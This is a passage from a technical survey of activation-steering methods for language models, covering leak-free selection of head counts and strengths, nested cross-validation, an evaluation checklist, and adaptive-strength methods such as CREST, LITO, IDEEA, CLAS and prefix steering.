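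On Llama-2-7B-chat, the average score over five reasoning and mathematics tasks was 56.0% without the edit, 61.0% with settings chosen on 100 examples, and 61.3% with settings from the full sweep. Choosing settings on 100 examples took about five minutes on one H100 GPU for COPA, a test of cause and effect. Feng and colleagues don't state which questions the full sweep used, and their data summary lists only contrastive pairs and test questions. If the full sweep used the test questions, its 61.3% is slightly inflated, and its true advantage over the smaller search is less than 0.3 percentage points.

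About 100 questions can be enough to choose the settings, provided that several hundred others are used to measure the score, because finding a good setting takes fewer questions than measuring how good it is. On COPA, accuracy varied by no more than 1.5% as the strength ranged from 20 to 50 and the number of heads from 64 to 100, so a noisy search could pick almost any setting in that region without much loss. The score needs separate questions because, as the earlier table shows, trying 30 settings on 100 questions can produce an apparent gain of 4.5 points when there is no real gain. Detecting rare side effects such as collapse still takes a much larger sample.

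### Nested cross-validation and repeated splits

When labelled questions are scarce, nested cross-validation lets each one serve in both roles without leaking. With five folds it works like this:

1. Set one fifth of the questions aside as the outer test fold.
2. Divide the rest into a fitting set and a validation set.
3. Compute the directions and rank the heads on the fitting set, then choose K and α on the validation set.
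4. Run the chosen setting once on the outer test fold.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds, and pool the five sets of test answers.

Choosing the settings on separate validation questions need not take much computation. For TruthfulQA's 817 questions, with five folds, 30 settings and 100 validation questions per fold, the edited models write 5 × 30 × 100 + 817 = 15,817 answers. Running all 30 settings on every question would take 24,510 answers and still give a biased score.

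The selected values of K and α may differ across the five folds, so the pooled score measures how well the whole selection procedure works, not how good any one setting is. If the settings differ widely but the folds score about the same, the exact values don't matter much. Running the selection once more on all the data gives a single setting for use, and the pooled score serves as the estimate of its performance.

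A simpler option is to draw several random validation–test splits. Ye, Ran and colleagues did this for whole-layer edits in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026). They compared steering vectors built from different texts and token positions, such as the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour and the average over a written answer that showed it. Their main results use the best score from a grid of layers and strengths, which they acknowledge may overstate what a single preselected setting would achieve. They then repeated the comparison on five random splits, using only the validation questions to choose both layers and the strength.

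| Model | Advantage of the prompt vector, best of grid | Advantage on held-out questions | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 points | 19.8 | 14.7 to 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 28.7 | 21.9 to 35.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.5 | 28.1 | 20.8 to 34.8 |

The advantage shrank by two to three points, or about 8%, so the conclusion still holds. The separate scores may have fallen by more, because picking the best cell inflated both vectors' scores, and some of that inflation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

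### Searching fewer settings

Some choices don't need a sweep at all. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, choose the layer for a whole-layer edit from the activations that already supply the steering vector. They project the activations of both classes onto the difference-of-means direction and calculate

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average projections for examples with and without the behaviour, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. A high $d'$ means that the classes are well separated at that layer. They then test five strengths only at the layers with the highest $d'$.

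The full search covers 22 layers and takes 110 runs. The table shows the median share of the best layer's gain that the shorter searches recovered, across three models and five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination.

| Output and source of the vector | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Written answers, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
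| Written answers, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Written answers, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The shortcut failed in some cases that the medians don't show. With vectors from the last token of the prompt, Llama's hallucination score reached 0.60 at the top three layers but 0.97 at the best layer. The validation sets were also small, with 50 questions for multiple choice and 32 for written answers. Still, the shortcut reduces selection bias as well as compute, because chance inflates the best score from 15 settings about a third less than the best score from 110.

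$d'$ may not rank attention heads equally well. An edit to the residual stream changes the vector that every later layer reads, while a head can separate two classes perfectly and have no influence on the answer. When hundreds of heads have perfect probes, as Cai and colleagues found, $d'$ could break the ties, because it keeps rising after accuracy has reached 100%. It would be sensible to use $d'$ to narrow the search to a few layers and then rank the heads there by patching or attribution. It is safer to compute $d'$ on examples that weren't used to find the direction. Otherwise, with 100 examples per class, as in the calculation at the start of this section, an uninformative head would have a $d'$ of about 1.6.

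### Limit the damage first, then maximise the gain

A sweep gives each setting several scores, so choosing one setting requires a rule for using them together. If the rule is a weighted sum, a large gain can outweigh broken answers. It is safer to discard every setting whose damage exceeds a fixed limit, then choose the one with the highest gain from the rest.

Hundia and colleagues apply this rule to written answers. They consider a strength at a given layer only if more than 28 of the 32 validation answers score at least 1 out of 2 for fluency. Among the strengths that pass, they choose the one with the highest behaviour score. They added the fluency requirement because the judge could mistake degenerate text for successful steering.

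They say that most settings in their experiment gave either very few bad answers or a large majority of bad answers, so nearby limits would exclude much the same settings. But 32 answers are too few to enforce a strict limit. A setting that fails on three of the 32 is accepted, yet its true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. If it failed on only three of about 80 answers, a true rate above 10% could be ruled out at the same confidence.

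The same rule works for attention heads, with limits on informativeness, collapse, refusals and unrelated benchmarks. Limits set after the sweep become another fitted setting, because it is easy to raise a 5% limit to 6% when the best-looking cell has a rate of 5.5%.

### Copied defaults, and TruthfulQA as a tuning target

K = 48 and α = 15, the values from the original ITI paper, are not reliable defaults. In LLaMA-7B, 48 heads are under 5% of the total, but they would be 18% of those in the language part of Gemma3-4B. Even for LLaMA-7B, the best α was not always 15.

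The best settings vary just as widely in newer work. Across seven tasks and three models, AUSteer's best count ranged from 2 to 100 and its best strength from 8 to 100. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in their simplified model that the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, even when the model and the direction are fixed. A copied default is therefore a reasonable centre for a grid search, but the search is still needed.

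A default has the advantage that nobody fitted it to the new test questions, except on TruthfulQA. K = 48 and α = 15 came from TruthfulQA questions, so using them there on another model carries over a little of the original selection. Defaults also make poor baselines. A new method tuned on 300 examples will often beat ITI at its 2023 settings only because it was tuned.

TruthfulQA has further problems as a tuning target. Li and colleagues tested with its standard prompt, which contains an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and an example of that reply. An edit can raise the truthfulness score just by making the model follow this instruction more often. The best α under this prompt may be wrong for users who don't include it. Li and colleagues also computed their directions without the prompt, so fitting and testing used different formats.

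The automatic grading can also be wrong. One answer counted as having changed from false to true warned that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg. Another described winters in London and New York as similar, although the reference answer is that New York is colder and has more snow. A third, to a question about which cities get more rain than Seattle, gave only Seattle's own rainfall. If the judge marks evasive or slightly less wrong answers as true, a sweep will favour the strengths that produce them.

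The TruthfulQA questions have also been public since 2021. Li and colleagues believed that LLaMA's training data did not contain them, but noted that GPT-4's developers had not checked theirs. A newer model may have memorized the answers, and an α tuned on memorized answers may not help with misconceptions that the training data didn't correct. TruthfulQA is still useful for comparison with earlier papers, but a few hundred new questions that resemble the intended use are better for choosing settings.

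### A protocol, in order

1. Put related examples into groups, such as all the answers to one question, paraphrases, and questions that share a template. Divide the groups, not the single examples, into fitting, validation and test sets. Use 100 to 300 questions for validation and at least 500 for the test. If a fifth of 500 answers change between right and wrong, the standard error of the gain is 2 points.
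2. Write down the prompts, the measures, the limits on damage and the grid.
3. Compute directions and σ on the fitting set. Rank the heads on examples that the probes did not train on, and repeat the ranking with shuffled labels to find the chance level.
4. Keep the search to about 15 to 30 settings. Double K from row to row, and match the strengths by KL divergence so that no row is far too weak or too strong.
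5. Run the grid on the validation set and discard every setting that exceeds a limit.
6. Find the highest remaining gain, then choose the weakest edit whose gain is within one standard error of it. If that edit lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid and repeat on the validation set.
7. Freeze everything, including the code that extracts and grades answers. Run the test set once with the chosen edit, the unedited model, a random direction, and a plain prompt that asks for the behaviour.
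8. Run the frozen edit on a second dataset from a different source.
9. Report the validation score next to the test score. A large gap suggests that selection found luck rather than a better setting.

Anyone who changes the edit after seeing the test results is using the test set as a validation set and needs new questions for the final score.

### Checklist for judging a paper

- **Separate sets.** Look for the size and source of the fitting, validation and test sets. A single set described as "held out" may be held out from the directions but not from the choice of K and α.
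- **Unit of the split.** A random split of question-and-answer pairs puts the same question on both sides.
- **Size of the search.** Count the settings tried and the validation questions, and put them into the formula above. If the paper reports the best cell on its own selection questions, the gain should be several times the inflation.
- **Baselines.** Every method should get a search of similar size, over a range that includes strengths low enough to do almost nothing.
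- **Edges.** A best value at the end of its range means that the search stopped too early.
- **Untouched data.** Compare the gains on benchmarks that influenced the settings with the gains on those that did not. CREST passes this test for answer length.
- **Consistency.** The same model on the same benchmark should have similar scores throughout the paper. Differences between tables give a rough idea of the noise.
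- **A plain prompt.** On GSM8K, COMPASS raised Llama-3.1-8B to 83.7%, but asking the model to reason step by step gave 83.4% without any edit. The benefit of the edit was shorter answers, not higher accuracy.
- **Side effects at the chosen setting.** Some papers measure the gain at one strength and general ability at a weaker one, or with fewer heads. Both have to come from the same frozen edit.

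## Varying the strength by head, input and token

Choosing K and α on validation questions gives a single strength for every edited head, prompt and token. One value may not suit them all, because some heads respond more than others to a push of the same size, and a model about to give a true answer needs no push towards the truth. The edit also accumulates as the model generates text. An edit in any layer but the last changes the keys and values that the model stores for each token, so a later token receives the edit directly and again through the earlier tokens it attends to.

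Several methods vary the strength by head, input or token. Many of them also edit less overall, which reduces side effects whether or not the strength goes to the right places. Comparing methods at equal gain can show whether the reduction comes from better placement or from less editing, but few papers do this.

### A separate strength for each head

ITI adjusts for differences between heads by measuring each offset in standard deviations of that head's output. Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025), in *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, found that heads in different layers still differed in sensitivity after this adjustment. They dropped this scaling and tuned the strengths separately. In their task, Llama-3.1-8B checks whether part of a spacecraft or moon base design meets a written requirement. The unedited model answers yes far too often.

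Their search starts with all the heads in one layer at the same strength. As long as the text stays coherent, it raises the strength until the output contains no false claims that a requirement is met. It then lowers the strength to see whether the model can correctly identify more of the requirements that are met. If the result is good enough, the search splits the heads in half and repeats the process on each half. Finally, it combines the best groups from different layers.

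The best configurations edited one to five of the model's 1,024 heads. Head 24 in layer 14 had an edit strength of 24.9 on its own, 13.5 alongside two other heads and 7.3 alongside four. The right strength for a head therefore depends on which other heads are edited, and adding a head means retuning the others.

Darm and colleagues had only 76 labelled requirements. They used 36 to build the edit and tested it on the other 40, half of which the designs met. For the test, they raised the strengths by 30% to 50%, until repeated runs agreed. In the table, precision is the share of yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of met requirements for which the model answered yes. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

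| Condition | Precision | Recall | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56% | 97% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned | 72% | 65% | 70% |
| Three heads (8.4, 8.4 and 20.2) | 78% | 7% | 53% |
| One head (32.4) | 93% | 25% | 62% |
| One head, majority of six answers | 100% | 7% | 54% |

The edit mostly made the model answer "no" more often. With one head edited, it answered about as many questions correctly as before. The perfect precision in the last row is based on one or two "yes" answers per run. The edit may still suit engineers who want no false approvals, but this result doesn't show that the model assesses designs more accurately. The experiment also provides no evidence that separate strengths help, because the configuration that did best on the test had only one head, and the experiment didn't compare separate strengths with a shared one.

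It is possible to vary the strength by head without a search. Suppose that the heads' effects are independent, and that head $h$ adds gain $g_h$ per unit of strength and damage $c_h$ at a strength of one. For a given total gain, the total damage is smallest when

$$\alpha_h \propto \frac{g_h}{c_h}$$

The table applies this to an earlier example in which 10 heads have a gain of 1 each, 40 have a gain of 0.25 each, the damage per head is equal, and the target gain is 150.

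| Edit | Strength of the top 10 | Strength of the other 40 | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 only | 15 | 0 | 2,250 |
| All 50, shared strength | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2,813 |
| All 50, separate strengths | 12 | 3 | 1,800 |

The weak heads are worth including only if each head has its own strength. One can estimate $g_h$ from attribution scores and $c_h$ from the KL divergence when only that head is edited, which leaves only the overall α to tune. Errors in these estimates will reduce the benefit, especially where $c_h$ is close to zero and the formula gives a very large strength.

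AUSteer uses a similar shortcut to scale individual numbers within a head's output. Feng and colleagues multiply each selected number by $1 + \gamma_i$, where $\gamma_i$ depends on one global α and on how well that number separates good examples from bad ones. The numbers that separate the examples best get the strongest edit, and there are no extra strengths to tune. As with probe accuracy, good separation doesn't guarantee that editing a number will affect the answer.

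### Amplifying what the head already has

In projective steering, the amplifying edit of Stöhr and colleagues, the shift $\alpha \langle h - \mu, v \rangle v$ varies with the input because it depends on the head's output $h$. For example, suppose a head outputs only two numbers, with mean $\mu = (1, 2)$ and a direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ that points from "right" to "left". An output of $(1.06, 2.08)$ differs from the mean by $(0.06, 0.08)$, and the projection of this difference onto $v$ is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.1. At their chosen strength of $\alpha = 2.75$, the edit adds 2.75 × 0.1 = 0.275 times $v$, so the output barely moves. The table compares this with a fixed offset of 2.75, measuring positions along $v$ from the mean.

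| Position before | After fixed offset | After projective steering |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.75 | −3.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 7.5 |

The fixed offset turns a "right" signal into a "left" one and produces a strong signal in a head that favored neither side, whereas projective steering keeps every output on its original side.

The average F1 gains of 2.0 to 7.2 points come from a few tests. Ministral3-3B gained 20.4 points on telling left from right with flat shapes and 24.0 on telling front from behind in photographs, but its score changed by at most 2.3 points on five of the other six tests. InternVL3.5-4B gained 12.6 and 4.1 points on the two tests it didn't already answer perfectly.

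Fixed offsets did much worse, and a poorly chosen strength doesn't explain the gap. Even when Stöhr and colleagues picked the best strength separately for three of the more promising cases, accuracy on new examples rose by only 2.0 to 3.1 points. But the two methods also use different directions. The fixed offset points from wrong answers towards right ones, while $v$ separates one spatial answer from its opposite. A fixed push along $v$ wouldn't work as a substitute, because it would favour one answer, such as "left", whatever the image showed.

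Two methods with similar gains provide some evidence that adapting the edit to the input reduces harm to other tasks. SCALINGVIS, which rescales attention to the image in every head of the language part, raised Gemma3-4B's F1 on spatial questions by 5.9 points but lowered it on three sets of general questions by an average of 3.3, 1.0 and 4.0 points. Projective steering, which adapts to the input, raised F1 on spatial questions by 7.2 points and changed the general scores by at most 0.3 points on average. However, it edited only one head, so its smaller effect on general questions may come from editing fewer heads rather than from adapting to the input.

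The method fails when the selected heads have no useful signal. Gemma could tell front from behind no better than chance, and the edit changed its F1 on those tests by 0.1 points or less. Stöhr and colleagues suggest that the heads' outputs were close to their means, so there was nothing to amplify. They see this as a safeguard against amplifying noise, but if noise moves an output far from the mean in the wrong direction, the edit pushes it further that way.

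### Removing a component and restoring the length

CREST has no α, because it removes a head's whole component along one direction. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* gives the rule as

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert x - \langle x, v \rangle v \rVert} \left( x - \langle x, v \rangle v \right)$$

where $x$ is a head's output and $v$ is the direction to remove, which must have length one for the rule to remove it completely. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, subtracting the component along $v$ leaves $(0, 4)$, and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives $(0, 5)$. An output of $(0.3, 5)$ has little to remove and becomes about $(0, 5.01)$. The size of the edit follows from the input.

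Restoring the length keeps the output within its usual range, but it enlarges whatever remains. For example, an output of $(4.9, 1)$ becomes $(0, 5)$, so the second number grows fivefold, whether it carries information or noise. The risk is greatest in heads whose output lies mostly along $v$. This may be common, because $v$ comes from the head's average output during checking and backtracking, without subtracting its output during ordinary steps, so it can include whatever the head outputs all the time.

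The rule has other settings besides the number of heads, which the CREST paper calls the only hyperparameter. To reduce noise, CREST keeps only the part of $v$ that lies along the main directions of variation in its layer, and the number of directions to keep is one such setting. Another is the list of words that mark a step as checking or backtracking.

On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 92.4% with CREST, using an average of 2,661 tokens. A simpler method, which makes words such as "Wait" less likely, reached the same accuracy with 3,173 tokens. The main results don't include CREST's earlier rule, which subtracts αv, so they can't show whether removing the component works better than a well-chosen fixed strength.

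### Trying several strengths and choosing an answer

LITO, an early method for adapting the strength, answers each question at several strengths and then selects an answer. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) started by observing that Llama2-Chat-7B got different questions right at different strengths. It got some questions, such as which flag is red with a gold star, wrong at every strength.

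LITO runs ITI at α = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 to get five answers. For each answer, it averages the model's last-layer activations over the tokens. An LSTM, a small network for sequences, takes the five averages in order and predicts which answers are correct. Of those, LITO returns the one the model gave with the most confidence. If the LSTM predicts that none is correct, LITO returns "I have no comment".

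The score is $\sqrt{\text{truthfulness} \times \text{accuracy}}$, where declining to answer counts as truthful but not accurate. The table shows results for Llama2-Chat-7B. The ITI column uses the best of the five strengths, chosen after seeing the results.

| Questions | Unedited | ITI, best strength | Most confident answer, or decline | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 38.8 |
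| SciQ (science) | 65.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.6 |

Much of LITO's benefit probably comes from declining to answer. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right scores 30. If it instead declines half of the questions it would have got wrong, its truthfulness rises to 65% and its score to 44, even though it gives no more correct answers. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO gives up some accuracy for truthfulness.

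The sequence of strengths also seems to add little. On Natural Questions, the LSTM classified 71.9% of answers correctly, while a network that judges each answer separately classified 69.6% correctly. A good filter on the answers of a single edited model might do nearly as well without generating every answer five times.

### Contextual methods in 2026

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strength α fixed and varies the direction. The method sorts each head's outputs for true answers into two to six clusters, does the same for false answers, and pairs the clusters so that the directions between them are as similar as possible. At each token, it selects one direction for each head, either the one belonging to the nearest cluster or the one that changes the head's output least sideways.

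Across six models, IDEEA raised the true\*informative score on TruthfulQA by an average of 9.9% over the best method with a fixed direction. Part of this gain may come from a larger search. Wang and colleagues tried nine settings for ITI (three head counts and three strengths) but 45 for each version of IDEEA, because they also varied the number of clusters. The highest strength they tried was α = 6, although ITI's best strengths on LLaMA-7B were 15 and 20.

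Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS) learns the strength from examples. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, add $(c \cdot h + b)\,v$ to the residual stream after every layer, where $h$ is the current activation, $v$ is a fixed direction, and training sets the vector $c$ and the number $b$ for each layer. Although CLAS edits whole layers, its formula covers the head edits above as well:

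| Method | Distance moved along $v$ |
|---|---|
| ITI | $\alpha\sigma$ |
| Projective steering | $\alpha\,(v \cdot h - v \cdot \mu)$ |
| CREST, before rescaling | $-\,v \cdot h$ |
| CLAS | $c \cdot h + b$ |

Hsu and colleagues trained on only ten example answers for each of 11 tasks and tested on 50 prompts per task. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random directions. The table shows average accuracy.

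| Model | Fixed strength, random direction | Fixed strength, task direction | CLAS, random direction | CLAS, task direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.9% | 51.3% | 46.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 65.1% | 72.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 73.8% | 63.1% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.6% | 74.4% | 65.6% | 88.0% |

CLAS works surprisingly well with random directions, and on Qwen it even beats a fixed strength applied to the right direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, $c$ and $b$ contain about 131,000 trained numbers, which gives CLAS much more freedom than a method that only sets the steering strength. CLAS also gives each layer its own strength, while the fixed edit uses one strength for all layers. Some of the gain may come from this extra freedom rather than from adapting the strength to each prompt.

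Results from DSAS, a simpler method in the same tests, support this reading. DSAS uses a probe to decide when to steer and multiplies the probe's output by one shared strength. With the same directions, it scored 75.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 49.0% on Llama-3.2-1B, close to the fixed edit on both. Adapting to the input seems to help little by itself.

The benefit of CLAS also depends on the task. It beat the fixed strength by 34 points at getting models to reason through school mathematics and by about 22 on translation, but by less than 2 on positive sentiment, and it was nearly 5 points behind on elaborate vocabulary. Hsu and colleagues also steered models towards one task and tested them on the others. When the target was refusing unsafe requests or complying with harmful ones, CLAS interfered with the other tasks about as much as the fixed strength did, so there is no sign that it reduces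 side effects in general. Tuning CLAS on Llama-3.1-8B took an average of 195 seconds, compared with 3,910 for a sweep over fixed strengths, because training doesn't require the model to write out answers.

### Editing only some tokens

The simplest way to stop an edit from accumulating is to skip some tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) edit each token with probability $p$, a method called Bernoulli sparse steering. They add a vector to the whole residual stream at one layer, so the results may not carry over to heads.

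As the share of edited tokens grew, steering Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text steadily increased both perplexity and repetition. The next table shows how much of the intended effect remained for that task and for making the model's writing sound fearful. Both effects are changes in a classifier's average probability, and α is the same in every row.

| Tokens edited | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
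|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

For toxicity, editing half of the tokens achieved 90% of the effect of editing 87% of them. This suggests the full edit was stronger than necessary, and that lowering α at every token might have worked just as well. For fear, editing half achieved only 43% of the effect, so editing fewer tokens mostly just weakened the edit. The best strength for fear was higher when the program edited fewer tokens, as expected if strength and the number of edited tokens partly substitute for each other.

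Eshraghi and colleagues don't compare sparse and full edits at equal gain. A rough calculation suggests that skipping tokens at random could make matters worse. Suppose the gain is proportional to $p\alpha$, and each edited token adds damage proportional to α², independently of the others. Keeping the gain constant at $p\alpha = \alpha_1$, where $\alpha_1$ is the strength needed when every token is edited, gives

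$$\text{damage} \propto p\,\alpha^2 = \frac{\alpha_1^2}{p}$$

Editing half of the tokens then requires twice the strength and does twice the damage. If the effects of different tokens build on each other fully, the damage depends on $(p\alpha)^2$, and skipping tokens does not change the damage at equal gain. By the same calculation, it is better to spread an edit over more heads.

Eshraghi and colleagues also used three safeguards throughout: they restored the activation's original length, limited how far it could extend along the steering direction, and penalized repeated words. Together these cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. They attribute this to more natural activations, not a weaker edit, but the comparison reports no toxicity scores, and limits on length and distance can also reduce the intended effect. The repetition penalty directly lowers repetition,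 which is one of the two measures of damage.

### Editing only the start

Skipping tokens makes more sense if some matter more than others. The first few may well matter more, because everything the model writes later can attend to them. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use a method they call Prefix Steering, which edits a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes only that token.

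An instruction in the prompt adds keys and values that later tokens can read, with no further change to the model's activations. Editing an existing token also changes its key and value. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable edit to one token gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding one token to the prompt. The proof covers a single layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. The match can become less exact as the reading token changes, but the error is at most proportional to the distance from the cases where the match is exact.

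The experiments cover four models and five tasks, using two existing steering methods. They varied both the duration and strength of the edits and compared the trade-offs between control and general ability. At a similar level of control, short edits often preserved more general ability than editing every token. Among these methods, this is the most direct evidence that changing where the strength is applied can reduce side effects for the same gain. In some cases, short edits also did better than prompting or policies that adapt the strength. Their effect lasted long enough to control the format of a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

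These are again edits to the residual stream. For attention heads, the layer would matter a great deal. An edit to a head in the last layer changes the prediction at that position but not the keys and values used at later positions. If the edit were applied only to the last token of the prompt, it could directly affect only the first token of the answer. Brief edits are therefore more promising for heads in the early and middle layers.

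### The cost in extra settings

Most of these methods add something that someone has to choose or train, and only CREST and CLAS do away with α altogether.

| Method | What it adds to the choice of heads or layers | Is there still an α? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate strengths | One value per head or group of heads | Several |
| Projective steering | Nothing to tune; a mean and a direction per head, for image and text tokens separately | Yes |
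| CREST | Number of directions kept; list of marker words | No |
| IDEEA | Number of clusters; rule for picking a direction | Yes |
| LITO | List of strengths; a trained classifier and its examples | Several |
| CLAS | Example answers; training settings | No |
| Sparse steering | Share of tokens; limits on the activation; repetition penalty | Yes |
| Prefix Steering | Length of the span | Yes |

Because extra settings enlarge the search, a fixed edit deserves as many trials, with more values of α in place of the additional settings.

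Two controls can show whether adapting the strength to each prompt helps. For an edit along a fixed direction, both start by recording the strength that the method applies to each prompt. The first control then applies the average strength to every prompt, and the second shuffles the recorded strengths among the prompts. If shuffling doesn't change the gain or the side effects, the method isn't matching the strength to the prompt, and a fixed edit would be simpler.
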